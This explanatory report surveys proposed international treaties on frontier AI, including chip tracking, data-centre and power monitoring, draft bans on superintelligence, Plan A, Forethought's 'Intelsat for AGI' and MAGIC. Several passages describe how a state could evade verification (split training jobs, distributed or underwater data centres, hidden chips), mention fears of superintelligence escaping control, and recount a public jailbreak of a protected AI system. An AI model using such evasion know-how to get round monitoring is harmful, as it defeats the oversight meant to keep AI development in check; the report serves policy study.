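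Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the United States regarded as civilian. American officials thought that only inspections could verify a ban, and that inspections would reveal too much about other military satellites.

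The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the only agreement in the worst category, and it has no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections, arguing that inspections would fail to catch cheating and would expose defence and business secrets.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has been more successful. Armies kept chemical weapons in a few specialised units, so inspectors could check those units without learning much about the rest of the army. The chemical industry was harder to check, because its products are in everything from paint to medicine, and companies pressed for rules to protect their trade secrets. Inspectors confirmed in 2023 that the last declared stockpile had been destroyed. But Syria, which joined in 2013, hid part of its programme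 and used chemical weapons again.

The study supports a general pattern more than a precise prediction. It covers 29 cases, counting the technologies that moved between boxes, and only seven of them are in the best and worst boxes. Vaynman and Volpe also relied on their own judgement to classify the technologies.

### Whether a superintelligence project would stand out

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the category of technology that is hardest to control by treaty. A model that plans deliveries for a supermarket could plan them for an army, and the difference may lie in code that an outsider cannot see. Because AI is becoming part of so many other systems, an inspector who studied that code might learn about weapons and products that the treaty did not cover. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments regulate what states do with AI rather than which AI they have. But other states could then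 respond only after the harm was done, which would be too late if the first superintelligence could dominate everyone.

Katzke and Futerman agree about AI in general but think a project to build superintelligence is different. It would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can see, so it would stand out from ordinary civilian work. No army or business depends on superintelligence, because it does not exist yet. A government could reduce the remaining risk by keeping its military AI in separate buildings. They admit that the argument weakens if developers learn to spread training across many sites, or if better algorithms make training runs much smaller.

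A data centre's size does not show what it is used for, since companies build the largest ones to train commercial models and serve customers. Inspectors would have to judge purpose unless the treaty banned every training run above a certain size, including civilian ones.

Coe and Vaynman discuss a similar idea for the 1930s, a ban on all motor vehicles. It would have been easy to check, because inspectors would not have had to tell army trucks from delivery vans, but it would have done far too much harm to the civilian economy. A limit on the largest AI training runs would do less harm, since people could keep using the models they already have. Such a limit would be practical as long as dangerous runs were much larger than ordinary ones.

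Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, point out that AI has no equivalent of the neutron detector. Researchers cannot yet examine a model's internals and prove to every expert's satisfaction what it will do, so inspectors would have to measure the hardware instead.

### Tracking the chips

Governments could start by tracking AI chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer this to searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and distributed training lets many small sites train a model together. Inspectors would record each chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre they monitor, where cameras would show if anyone removed it.

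Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think this could work today. Because so few companies supply the machines and parts, the other parties could cut off a factory that refused to cooperate. Nobody can yet hide a factory able to make frontier AI chips, although that may change if less advanced chips become good enough.

Parts of such a system already exist. Chipmakers keep sales records, and analysts use customs data to find smuggling routes. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 ways of controlling AI hardware by how soon they could work, and expects a full chip registry to need some engineering but no new research. Chips could also prove roughly where they are. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the answer. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick answer proves the chip is near. Ansari cites an estimate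 that several dozen servers would be enough and cost less than $1 million over several years. Each chip uses a secret key to answer, and research is still needed on how to stop anyone from copying the key and faking the chip's location.

The chips that companies have already sold are the harder part. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's figures on 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million to a company and attributed 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or to owners it could not identify. A country joining a treaty would have to declare its chips, and the other parties would need to find any it left out. Once they had found them all, they would not need to search again, provided they tracked every new chip.

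Rivals would also learn from a registry how much computing power a country's armed forces had, and perhaps where to find it. Scher and Thiergart note that a chip could report only its general location, which would show that nobody had moved it to another country but would not give an attacker a precise target.

### Finding the data centres

The largest data centres are easy to find. Analysts can recognise their cooling equipment in satellite images, and building permits and company documents often give the details. Such checks reveal little that a rival does not already know, so they hardly affect the trade-off between transparency and security.

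Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, enough for around 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Ten thousand chips is about 0.05% of the total in Epoch AI's figures. Epoch's public search had found the buildings that housed only 15% of all the chips, though it covered only large sites and had no access to secret intelligence.

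A building of that size, with 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed, could perform roughly 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about the size of the largest in 2025, would take about four years there. But if better algorithms cut the compute needed by two-thirds each year, a run started three years later could reach the same capability on the same chips in less than two months.

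A cheat could also divide the work among several sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, using ordinary internet connections. One project synchronised its computers only every 38 minutes, which makes the traffic hard to recognise. The models trained this way are far smaller than the best ones, and nobody knows whether the method will keep up with the frontier.

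*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that inspectors and satellites would struggle to find an underwater data centre. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or images would reveal one, which earlier work had hardly studied. It is unclear whether anyone could build an underwater data centre large enough for frontier training.

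People may be a better source of evidence than satellites, because a secret project needs engineers, suppliers and builders, any of whom might talk. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews would work for many kinds of violation. But a smaller site employs fewer people who could talk, and a project that used AI to do its research would employ fewer still.

### Following the electricity

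Training a large model uses a lot of power continuously for weeks or months. Utilities already measure how much power each site uses, and infrared cameras can detect the heat. Ansari considers power monitoring good enough today to find large groups of chips and estimate roughly how much computing they do.

Power data cannot show what the computing is for. A climate simulation also uses a lot of electricity continuously. Ansari found no published study of how often power data would raise a false alarm. In the model above, false alarms would wreck a deal if they were common enough, because a state that expected punishment anyway would have no reason to comply. Power readings are therefore most useful for deciding where to inspect next.

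A government that wanted to hide a site could put it next to an aluminium smelter or give it its own generators. Electricity use depends on the amount of computing, so better algorithms would weaken this check as much as they weaken satellite searches.

### Seeing what the chips are doing

If a treaty allowed large data centres, its parties would need to know what happened inside them. The trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets is most severe here, because the same machines may hold a company's model weights, its customers' data and military work.

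Cloud companies already record who uses their chips, how many and for how long. Ansari reports that software trained on such records identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But the users in that test were not trying to evade detection. A customer could also hide a large job by splitting it into many small ones. Training BLOOM, an open model released in 2022, took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations, which its developers could in principle have split into about 58 jobs of 10²² operations each.

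Researchers are working on several ways to get better answers without seeing secrets:

- **Repeating part of the work.** A data centre declares what its chips did, and a verifier repeats a sample and compares the results. Both sides would need a data centre that they trusted not to leak, and none exists.
- **Recording the traffic.** *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a group of chips, as evidence for later checks. It does not address chips that a state has not declared.
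- **Slowing the connections.** Inspectors could let 128 chips exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside. The group could still answer users' questions but could not easily join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think that this needs only small changes to existing equipment and no access to anyone's code. Training methods that need a hundredth of the usual bandwidth may defeat it.
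- **Metering on the chip.** A secure part of the chip, or a processor attached to it, would count operations and stop at a limit. Nobody has a working version that could withstand a government with the chip in its own laboratory.

Most of these plans do not cover chips that only run finished models. Yet a model can become more capable by spending longer on each problem, and thousands of copies of it could do AI research without anyone starting a large training run. If AI research by AI is what turns a lead into a monopoly, a treaty that monitored only training would miss much of the danger. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how to check limits on the research itself, and acknowledges that such work could also guide cheaters.

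The simplest check is to switch the chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the last resort when inspectors cannot be sure what a site is doing. It reveals no secrets, because idle chips aren't running anything, but the owner loses the use of them.

| | Available now | Still research | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip production and sales** | Sales records, customs data, factory visits | Tamper-resistant chips that report their location | Untraced old chips, smuggling, new factories outside the treaty |
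| **Large data centres** | Satellites, permits, visits, informants | Finding small or underwater sites | Smaller runs, training spread over many sites |
| **Power use** | Meters, infrared images | Telling AI from other heavy computing | Better algorithms, private generators |
| **What the chips run** | Inspectors, cameras, usage records, switching off | Repeating work, recording traffic, metering on the chip | Split jobs, gains made without training |

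### The tools that protect secrets are the least ready

Ansari finds that inspectors could enter data centres now. A treaty would most need devices that limit what inspectors learn there, but these are mostly still designs. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful, observing that physical access can often replace missing technology. Under Coe and Vaynman's theory, however, more access is what makes states refuse a deal.

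Ansari cites an estimate that chips with built-in meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of them were in use. If the leading chipmakers started now, they would reach that point between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one kind of add-on device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips, which would be much faster. In April 2026 Ansari still classed such devices as needing research.

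Both sides would also have to trust whoever made the device. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in one of its chips. Nvidia denied that there were any. Ansari thinks that even a government could not break into thousands of chips one by one, and worries more about someone altering the design before the factory makes them. If chips stopped working without regular permission from abroad, the country that issued the permission would have power over everyone else's AI. To prevent this, some designs would require permission from several governments.

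A neutral inspection agency could tell each party only whether the others were complying. Coe and Vaynman think this would remove the trade-off in principle, but the CIA's use of the inspections in Iraq shows why states might doubt that the inspectors were neutral. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by American, Chinese and British researchers, discusses how the two countries could turn broad promises about AI into claims that each could check, and how they could develop the tools jointly so that both trusted them.

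Delay would also make checking compliance harder. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI during which the world's computing power keeps growing. If the chips available to a cheat double every year, a secret project that would take a year at the start of the pause would take six months if started a year later, so the other side would have less time to notice and respond. In Gan's simulation, the agreement lasts until about month 25 if both countries do matching safety research that each can verify, and until about month 32 if monitoring costs half as much.

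In Gan's model, a leader that paused would keep its advantage for longer than the size of its lead alone would imply. Part of a follower's progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes.

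## Draft treaties that would stop everyone from building superintelligence

Several groups have already drafted treaties to halt or slow the most advanced AI. A ban on building superintelligence would prevent anyone from monopolizing it, and states would not need to agree on who should own it or how to share its profits. But most of the drafters worry mainly that superintelligence would escape its makers' control and might kill everyone, including the winner of the race to build it.

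Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, wrote the most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want a halt that could last decades, and they define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not wait for proof that an AI had this ability, so the draft treats any unauthorised work beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Oppenheimer and his fellow consultants took the same approach in 1946, when they proposed making any private uranium mine a violation, whatever its owner intended.

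### Two governments in charge

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but let everyone else continue, another country might catch up in a couple of years. The ban therefore has to cover the world, and only those two governments could enforce it.

The draft gives them control. They are the first members of an Executive Council, which decides by consensus and may admit others. A technical body under the council manages the detailed rules, and each council member can veto its decisions. Other countries can suggest amendments, but only the council can adopt them. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for nuclear material.

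An earlier draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, shares power more widely. It appeared online with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its council has fifteen seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members, and decides most questions by majority. Nobody has a veto, so eight votes could send inspectors into an American or a Chinese data centre. Baruch asked for something similar in 1946, and the Soviet Union refused. Scher and colleagues instead want the voting rules to reflect which countries have power over AI.

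### Limits on training

The draft limits training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use:

- **Above 10²⁴ operations**, training is illegal.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴**, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- **Below 10²²**, anyone may train a model without asking.

Developers also may not use more than 10²³ operations to improve an existing model. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

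The largest training run of 2025 used about 500 times the compute the ban allows, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. People could keep using those models, partly because nobody can withdraw the open-weight ones. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because no one can predict how much training would produce a dangerous system.

The draft would leave old models running because its drafters judged in August 2025 that existing models could not do much to advance AI research. They wrote that if models could, a treaty would have to control how models are used as well as how they are trained. Leading developers now rely on their models for a growing share of that research, so a treaty signed today would need the more invasive controls that the draft tried to avoid.

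### Chips in declared buildings

Each country would have 120 days to declare every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s and place it where inspectors could monitor it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected. A cluster of that size would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so leaving one undeclared would be a poor way to break the ban. Companies would still own their chips, and those with large data centres could leave them in place. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

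Members could normally buy new chips from each other, with inspectors tracking the chips, while non-members would normally get none. A member would need the council's consent to sell chipmaking machines, even to another member, because a state could build factories under the treaty and then leave it. The council could also cap the number of chips made worldwide each year.

### Limits on research

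A limit on compute weakens as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a legal training run of 10²⁴ operations could match the largest run of 2025 in less than six years. A breakthrough could shorten that time. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, provided about two years' worth of ordinary progress by itself.

The draft therefore bans research that would bring superintelligence closer, make it easier to train models at scattered sites, or produce more efficient AI chips. To enforce the ban, officials would interview researchers and track where they work, and whistleblowers could claim asylum abroad. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 research staff, few enough to make this possible. They concede that a few people working on a different kind of AI with ordinary computers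 would be much harder to find.

### Answering violations

A state that suspects another of cheating can demand an explanation, which is due within five days. The council can then order an inspection at 24 hours' notice, call for sanctions or require the offender to give up chips. But the council acts only by consensus, so the United States and China could each block any of these measures against itself.

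The two would have to rely on their intelligence agencies and on Article XII against each other. Article XII allows any member with credible evidence of a superintelligence project to sabotage it, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, as a last resort. The attacker must publicly explain its aim and stop once the threat is gone, and the other members promise not to retaliate. This resembles the deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described, and carries the same danger. A nuclear power whose data centres had just been bombed might retaliate despite its promise.

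A member can leave on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. During that year it must disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines or send them abroad. If it later works on superintelligence, the other members may attack it. Scher and colleagues found little precedent for such strict terms. A state that left to race to superintelligence would be unlikely to give up its chips first, so this clause also depends on the threat of force.

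Most of the other articles have older models:

| Articles | Subject | What Scher and colleagues drew on |
|---|---|---|
| **Preamble, I** | The basic ban | Non-Proliferation Treaty, ban on blinding lasers |
| **III** | Council and technical body | The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| **IV** | Training limits | 1974 treaty capping nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, 1922 Washington Naval Treaty |
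| **V** | Declaring and gathering chips | Ship inventories under the Washington treaty, data exchanges under the 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms |
| **VI** | Chip production | Monitoring of missile plants under the 1987 INF Treaty, Nuclear Suppliers Group |
| **VII** | What chips run | IAEA cameras and seals, sharing of missile test data under START |
| **VIII, IX** | Research | McMahon Act of 1946, a 1994 scheme that gave Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work |
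| **X, XI** | Inspections and disputes | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| **XII** | Use of force | UN Charter, sanctions and attacks on Iran's nuclear programme |
| **XIV** | Reviews every three years | Five-yearly reviews of the nuclear and biological weapons treaties |
| **XV** | Leaving | Chemical Weapons Convention, Outer Space Treaty |

Scher and colleagues point out that these precedents show only that states have accepted such rules before, not that the rules would work for AI.

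### A ceiling that rises

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil had already proposed a treaty in 2023 whose main provision was a global cap on compute. They left the creation of an agency to enforce it to later negotiations. Scher and colleagues add ways to find chips and control research, which make their version harder to evade but also much harder for governments to accept.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, proposes to slow AI development without ending it. It is a fictional history of a deal called Plan A, which the project recommends but does not predict. In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

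Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, explains the deal. The two governments take joint control of new chips, trace the old ones and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side can audit. Companies then keep training models below a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s the countries pause when AI is as able as the best human experts, and use that AI to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

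Plan A aims to prevent a monopoly by letting others catch up. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, says companies would have to publish how they train their models. Without an intelligence explosion or secret methods, several companies in several countries would reach the ceiling.

Kokotajlo also worries that if the deal fails, the race might resume with ten or a hundred times as much compute, because the world would have kept building data centres. Plan A would therefore give each government a kill switch for the other's new data centres. Alternatively, the United States might build its new ones in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without attacking the owner's territory.

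The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for making decisions. This is a serious gap, because the two governments would have to agree again each time they raised the ceiling. The draft by Scher and colleagues at least specifies that nothing changes when the parties disagree.

The politics of such a deal may be harder than its design. According to 80,000 Hours, the authors give Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports a range of 3–15%, along with the authors' estimate that the deal would have about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman objects that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies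 first and then invite China to match it.

### How a ban would end

Scher and colleagues would keep their ban until superintelligence was no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest several possible signs of this, such as years of success in alignment research (the study of how to make AI do what people intend) and expert agreement that the methods work. They set no date. Finke asks how states could write such an ending into a treaty, and examines the exit terms of eight earlier agreements:

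| Agreement | Planned duration | Notice for leaving | Who has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Washington Naval Treaty (1922)** | At least 14 years | 2 years | Japan |
| **Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968)** | 25 years, later made unlimited | 3 months | North Korea, though others dispute it |
| **Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)** | Unlimited | 6 months | United States |
| **Biological Weapons Convention (1972)** | Unlimited | 3 months | Nobody |
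| **Ozone agreements (1985, 1987)** | Unlimited | 1 year, after an initial period | Nobody |
| **START (1991)** | 15 years, renewable | 6 months | Nobody |
| **Paris climate agreement (2015)** | Unlimited | 1 year, after the first 3 years | United States, twice |
| **Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017)** | Unlimited | 1 year, longer during a war | Nobody |

The eight treaties set out how a dissatisfied state can leave, but not how the parties would know that the danger had passed. A treaty on AI has a greater need to define this, because its members would be giving up something they expect to want later.

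Finke judges conditions for ending a ban mainly by whether they track the real danger, and then by how much freedom they leave governments, how easily others can verify them and whether they have worked before. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but companies that expected the ban to lapse would spend its last years preparing to race. A long period without AI accidents would show little about systems not yet built, and someone who wanted to prolong the ban could cause an accident. If the ban ended only once a joint world project existed, any state whose membership was essential could keep the ban in place by staying out.

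Tying a treaty's limits to progress in safety would track the danger best, but that progress is hard to define. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the original trial would have relaxed its limits too soon.

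Finke would start the ban before settling the condition for ending it, because nobody can write a good one yet. The ban would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out when it should end. If governments still disagreed after that, they could extend the ban by two years or let it lapse. A member could leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it.

The four-month figure is based on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the legal limit and starts building a data centre. Developers have built a frontier data centre in as little as four months, so members need to be free to respond by the time it is ready. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. The four-month notice period protects members less from each other than from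 outsiders. If the United States left, China would have only four months' warning before a rival with far more chips could start racing to build superintelligence.

### Whether a ban protects the leader

A ban could preserve the lead of whichever country is ahead when it starts. Scher and colleagues say more about the opposite complaint, that the United States would lose its lead, and they list this among the drawbacks of their plan. The plan's training limit is far below the training runs that the best American and Chinese developers already do, so neither country could train a better model. Astral Codex Ten adds that China is currently behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

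But the draft by Scher and colleagues would leave American companies with a much larger stock of chips, and they would restart with that advantage if the ban collapsed. Washington could also use its place on the council to stop China from buying better chipmaking machines, this time with the treaty's backing. China would have good reason to demand more equal stocks of chips or the power to disable American ones. Scher and colleagues mention mutual kill switches as an option, while Plan A relies on such measures.

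### The power of the enforcers

If two governments could decide who may own advanced chips, inspect other countries' data centres and bomb the data centres of violators, they would together hold a kind of monopoly. They could keep everyone else from the hardware behind modern AI, even though they would have no superintelligence themselves. They would also monitor researchers and computers at home much more closely than they do now.

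Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse these powers. They reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave the most powerful technology in history under the control of perhaps one to ten people. They suggest narrow legal powers, public reporting and control by several states as safeguards. Their comparison is persuasive if someone is likely to build a superintelligence that obeys its owner. For a small country that doubts this, the earlier draft's fifteen-member council offers better protection, although the great powers are less likely to accept it.

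### Cheats and outsiders

The more others comply with a ban, the more a cheater could gain, because a secret project that would be far behind in an open race might lead the world. Scher and colleagues would counter cheating with searches, informants, export controls and, ultimately, force. They acknowledge that leaders might one day have to either risk a hidden project succeeding or take the risk of ending the ban and building superintelligence themselves.

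The AI Futures Project rejects a complete and permanent pause partly for this reason. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* argues that such a pause would probably collapse within years or decades, and that the risk of a secret project succeeding would grow the longer it lasted. Under Plan A, investigators would find an estimated 98.5% of existing chips, and a country that hid the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. By then the pause should have served its purpose. The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project would have less than a 10% chance of winning, and concludes that cheating would not be worthwhile.

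About 16,500 chips would be 1.5% of the 1.1 million that Epoch AI attributes to China. If they were H100s running at 40% of their top speed, they would need nearly two and a half years to repeat the largest training run of 2025. The estimate of 98.5% may be optimistic, because Scher and colleagues think smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and investigators would have to find nearly all of them. A reader of the project's blog also pointed out that China might sign and cheat simply to slow the United States down, which would not require its secret project to win.

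### What people would have to wait for

A ban would delay any cures, wealth and scientific discoveries that more capable AI could bring. Scher and colleagues accept this delay because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. To reduce the harm from it, they would let people keep using existing models and build specialised systems for fields such as medicine. Kokotajlo thinks that even without further progress, AI would change the world over twenty years about as much as the internet did.

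Plan A would give up fewer of AI's benefits than the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. It predicts that the economy would roughly double every year during its proposed slowdown, faster than any country has ever grown, and Astral Codex Ten imagines cures for cancer by 2035. These forecasts depend on millions of AI systems as able as the best human experts. The draft treaty would forbid anyone to train such systems, because they could also do the research that leads to superintelligence.

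## Draft treaties that would share control of advanced AI

Some draft treaties would allow the systems that a ban would forbid, but stop any one state from controlling them. Members would get the benefits sooner than under a ban, but would have to agree on who owned the technology. The most detailed design is Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI", published in January 2026 and modelled on the satellite consortium of 1964. Several governments would own the only project allowed to build AGI and, eventually, superintelligence. Its author calls the plan work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong, but they make it possible to work out who would hold power.

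### Nine founders and a majority owner

Five of the nine founding members are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, included because the chip industry depends on them. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt.

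Members could train a model outside the project using more than 10²⁷ operations only if the project approved and could check that the model could not automate AI research. That threshold is about twice the number of operations used in the largest training run of 2025 and a thousand times the ceiling in the ban that Scher and colleagues drafted.

The shares in the project would go to four groups:

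- The United States gets 52%.
- The other eight founders get 15% between them.
- All countries "in good standing" get 10%. Half of this is divided equally among countries and half by population.
- Other countries, companies and individuals can buy the remaining 23% in stages, but only countries can vote.

A country does not have to join the project to stay in good standing, but it must not attack members, including by cyberattack, or train models above the limit without permission. In return, it gets its portion of the 10%, restricted access to the project's models, trade in AI products, and a promise that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries not in good standing lose all AI-related trade.

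### Who could pass a decision

Votes are proportional to shares. An ordinary decision needs a simple majority, so the United States could pass one alone and block any decision. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. They include choosing the developer, setting the basic rules the AI follows, deploying a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty. In Forethought's summary of the plan, major decisions also need the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine), but the draft treaty text omits this condition.

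The omission matters because the United States might have two-thirds of the votes by itself. The draft does not settle whether unsold shares count towards the total, or whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes. The result depends on the answers:

| Shares that count | American share of the votes | What the United States needs to reach two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| **All of them, because countries have bought the whole 23%** | 52% | 14.7 more points |
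| **All except the 23%, because companies hold it or it is unsold** | 67.5% | Nothing |
| **The founders' shares only** | 77.6% | Nothing |
| **Only founders vote, but a decision needs two-thirds of all shares** | 52% of all shares | All eight other founders, if each holds more than 0.33% |

If the total includes only voting shares, the United States holds two-thirds of the total by itself whenever at least 22% of shares carry no vote. This would normally be the case at the start, before many countries had bought in. With that two-thirds, the draft treaty would let the United States choose the developer, change the AI's rules and rewrite the treaty without anyone else's consent.

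With the condition about founders, it would need the agreement of five of the other eight. Any four of them could therefore block it, even though they would together hold only 7.5% of the shares if the eight had equal holdings. Almost all the protection in the plan comes from a rule that is not in the treaty text. Intelsat's interim agreement avoided this problem by always requiring some votes besides the American ones for important decisions.

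The founders together hold 67%, just over two-thirds. If they voted together, they could pass any major decision against everyone else, even if China had bought all the shares on sale. Some important choices might not count as major, because the draft's list does not mention raising the limit of 10²⁷ operations or approving a training run outside the project. If these are ordinary decisions, the United States alone could exempt an American company.

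### Off-switches and a divided key

The plan's main physical safeguards are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once AGI exists. Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founders would have access to off-switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide the means of unlocking them, so that six founders would have to agree before anyone could use them.

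Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, an annotated version of the plan, suggests using Shamir's secret sharing. In its simplest form, the key is the number where a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each founder receives a different point on the line. Any two founders can draw the line and find the key, but one founder alone learns nothing about it, because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. To require six founders instead of two, the project would replace the line with a polynomial curve of degree five, which takes six points to determine.

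This protects weights in storage better than weights in use. A data centre has to unlock a model to run it, and whoever controls the building might copy the model then. The United States could also train a replacement, since the American companies that built the first model would know how.

The plan does not specify how many founders it takes to use the off-switches. If one were enough, New Zealand could shut down everyone's AI or threaten to, and if all nine had to agree, the United States could block any shutdown. The author doubts that the United States would accept the switches, and offers a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy its own. If ownership matched the founders' shares, the eight founders other than the United States could destroy about 22% of the chips, a loss that an American breakaway project could survive.

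### Why the United States might join

One attraction for the United States is that other investors would share the cost. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if present trends continue. If investors paid in proportion to their shares and nobody paid for the reserved 10%, the United States would pay about $580 billion of that.

Sharing control could also help the United States recruit researchers. Foreign researchers may not want to help build AGI that only Washington controls, and some of the best American ones may not want to work for a purely national project or accept the strict security it would need. The United States would also get first claim on the most advanced chips, and its partners could promise not to supply countries outside the arrangement. The threats that allies could make if Washington refused would give it a further reason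 to agree.

How much this is worth depends on what American leaders expect from AI. If they think it will matter about as much as electricity or the internet, sharing the cost is the main argument for agreement. If they expect an intelligence explosion, they would give up much more for security, and their allies' threats would be more believable. Forethought thinks agreement is more likely if American leaders expect an intelligence explosion, but that they are more likely to compare AI to electricity or the internet.

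The difficulty with the second case is that a bigger prize also makes a leader harder to persuade. The plan therefore requires little of the United States, which keeps half the data centres and a majority of the votes. But lighter demands on the United States also mean less protection for the other members.

### Why others might accept so little

The alternative for the other founders is probably American AGI over which they have no say. Under the plan, they would get a share of the profits, the right to buy frontier chips, and a real veto if the rule about six founders remains. If the eight divided their shares in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would hold roughly 0.2% of the project and have no seat on the board, which is for countries with more than 1% of the investment.

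Countries outside the project would get much less. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year and every member of the United Nations was in good standing, the reserved shares would pay out $100 billion. India would receive about $9 billion, or $6 a person, while a country of one million people would receive about $265 a person. India might value the money less than the access to AI and the promise to respect its sovereignty.

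Taiwan is not a founder, despite its importance to the chip industry, because including it would make it harder for China to join. It could buy shares as "Chinese Taipei", perhaps at a discount in return for its factories. China could buy shares too, but it would not get an off-switch or a piece of the key.

### One laboratory for the world

An older proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), would put all advanced AI research in a single laboratory with a worldwide monopoly on training large models. Everyone else would have to keep training runs below a suggested limit of 10²⁴ operations, and cloud companies would block larger runs. Members would also track chips and refuse to export them to countries that had not signed.

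MAGIC would be in a neutral country such as Singapore and have no connection to the internet. Its scientists would work in separate groups, under surveillance, and could go to prison for revealing secrets. They would first try to build a provably safe model no more capable than the best of 2023, and would move on to stronger ones only if they succeeded. The first benefits would be scientific discoveries, which cost almost nothing to share with every member, and profits from more general AI would come later.

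Any state could join MAGIC, but most members would not see its most sensitive research. Hausenloy and colleagues accept this because a method for making small models safer might also make large ones more powerful, so the laboratory would have to vet its results before showing them even to members. *Taking control* (2023) promises that MAGIC would give the world democratic oversight of dangerous AI, but members would find it hard to oversee work they could not see. Hausenloy and colleagues propose no voting rules and set aside the question of whether governments would agree to the plan.

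### Inspectors and a chip club

Other designs leave development to companies and national governments and add an inspectorate. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, monitor large training runs, and help more countries benefit from AI. Members of a "Secure Chips Agreement" would enforce the standards by refusing to export large numbers of advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant.

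Few suppliers would have to cooperate, because many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. By comparison, each type of export-controlled nuclear equipment has between six and 59 manufacturers. The agreement would cover only about one in 400,000 of the world's chips. States would find it hard to stockpile the covered chips, because a new generation soon makes the old one uncompetitive.

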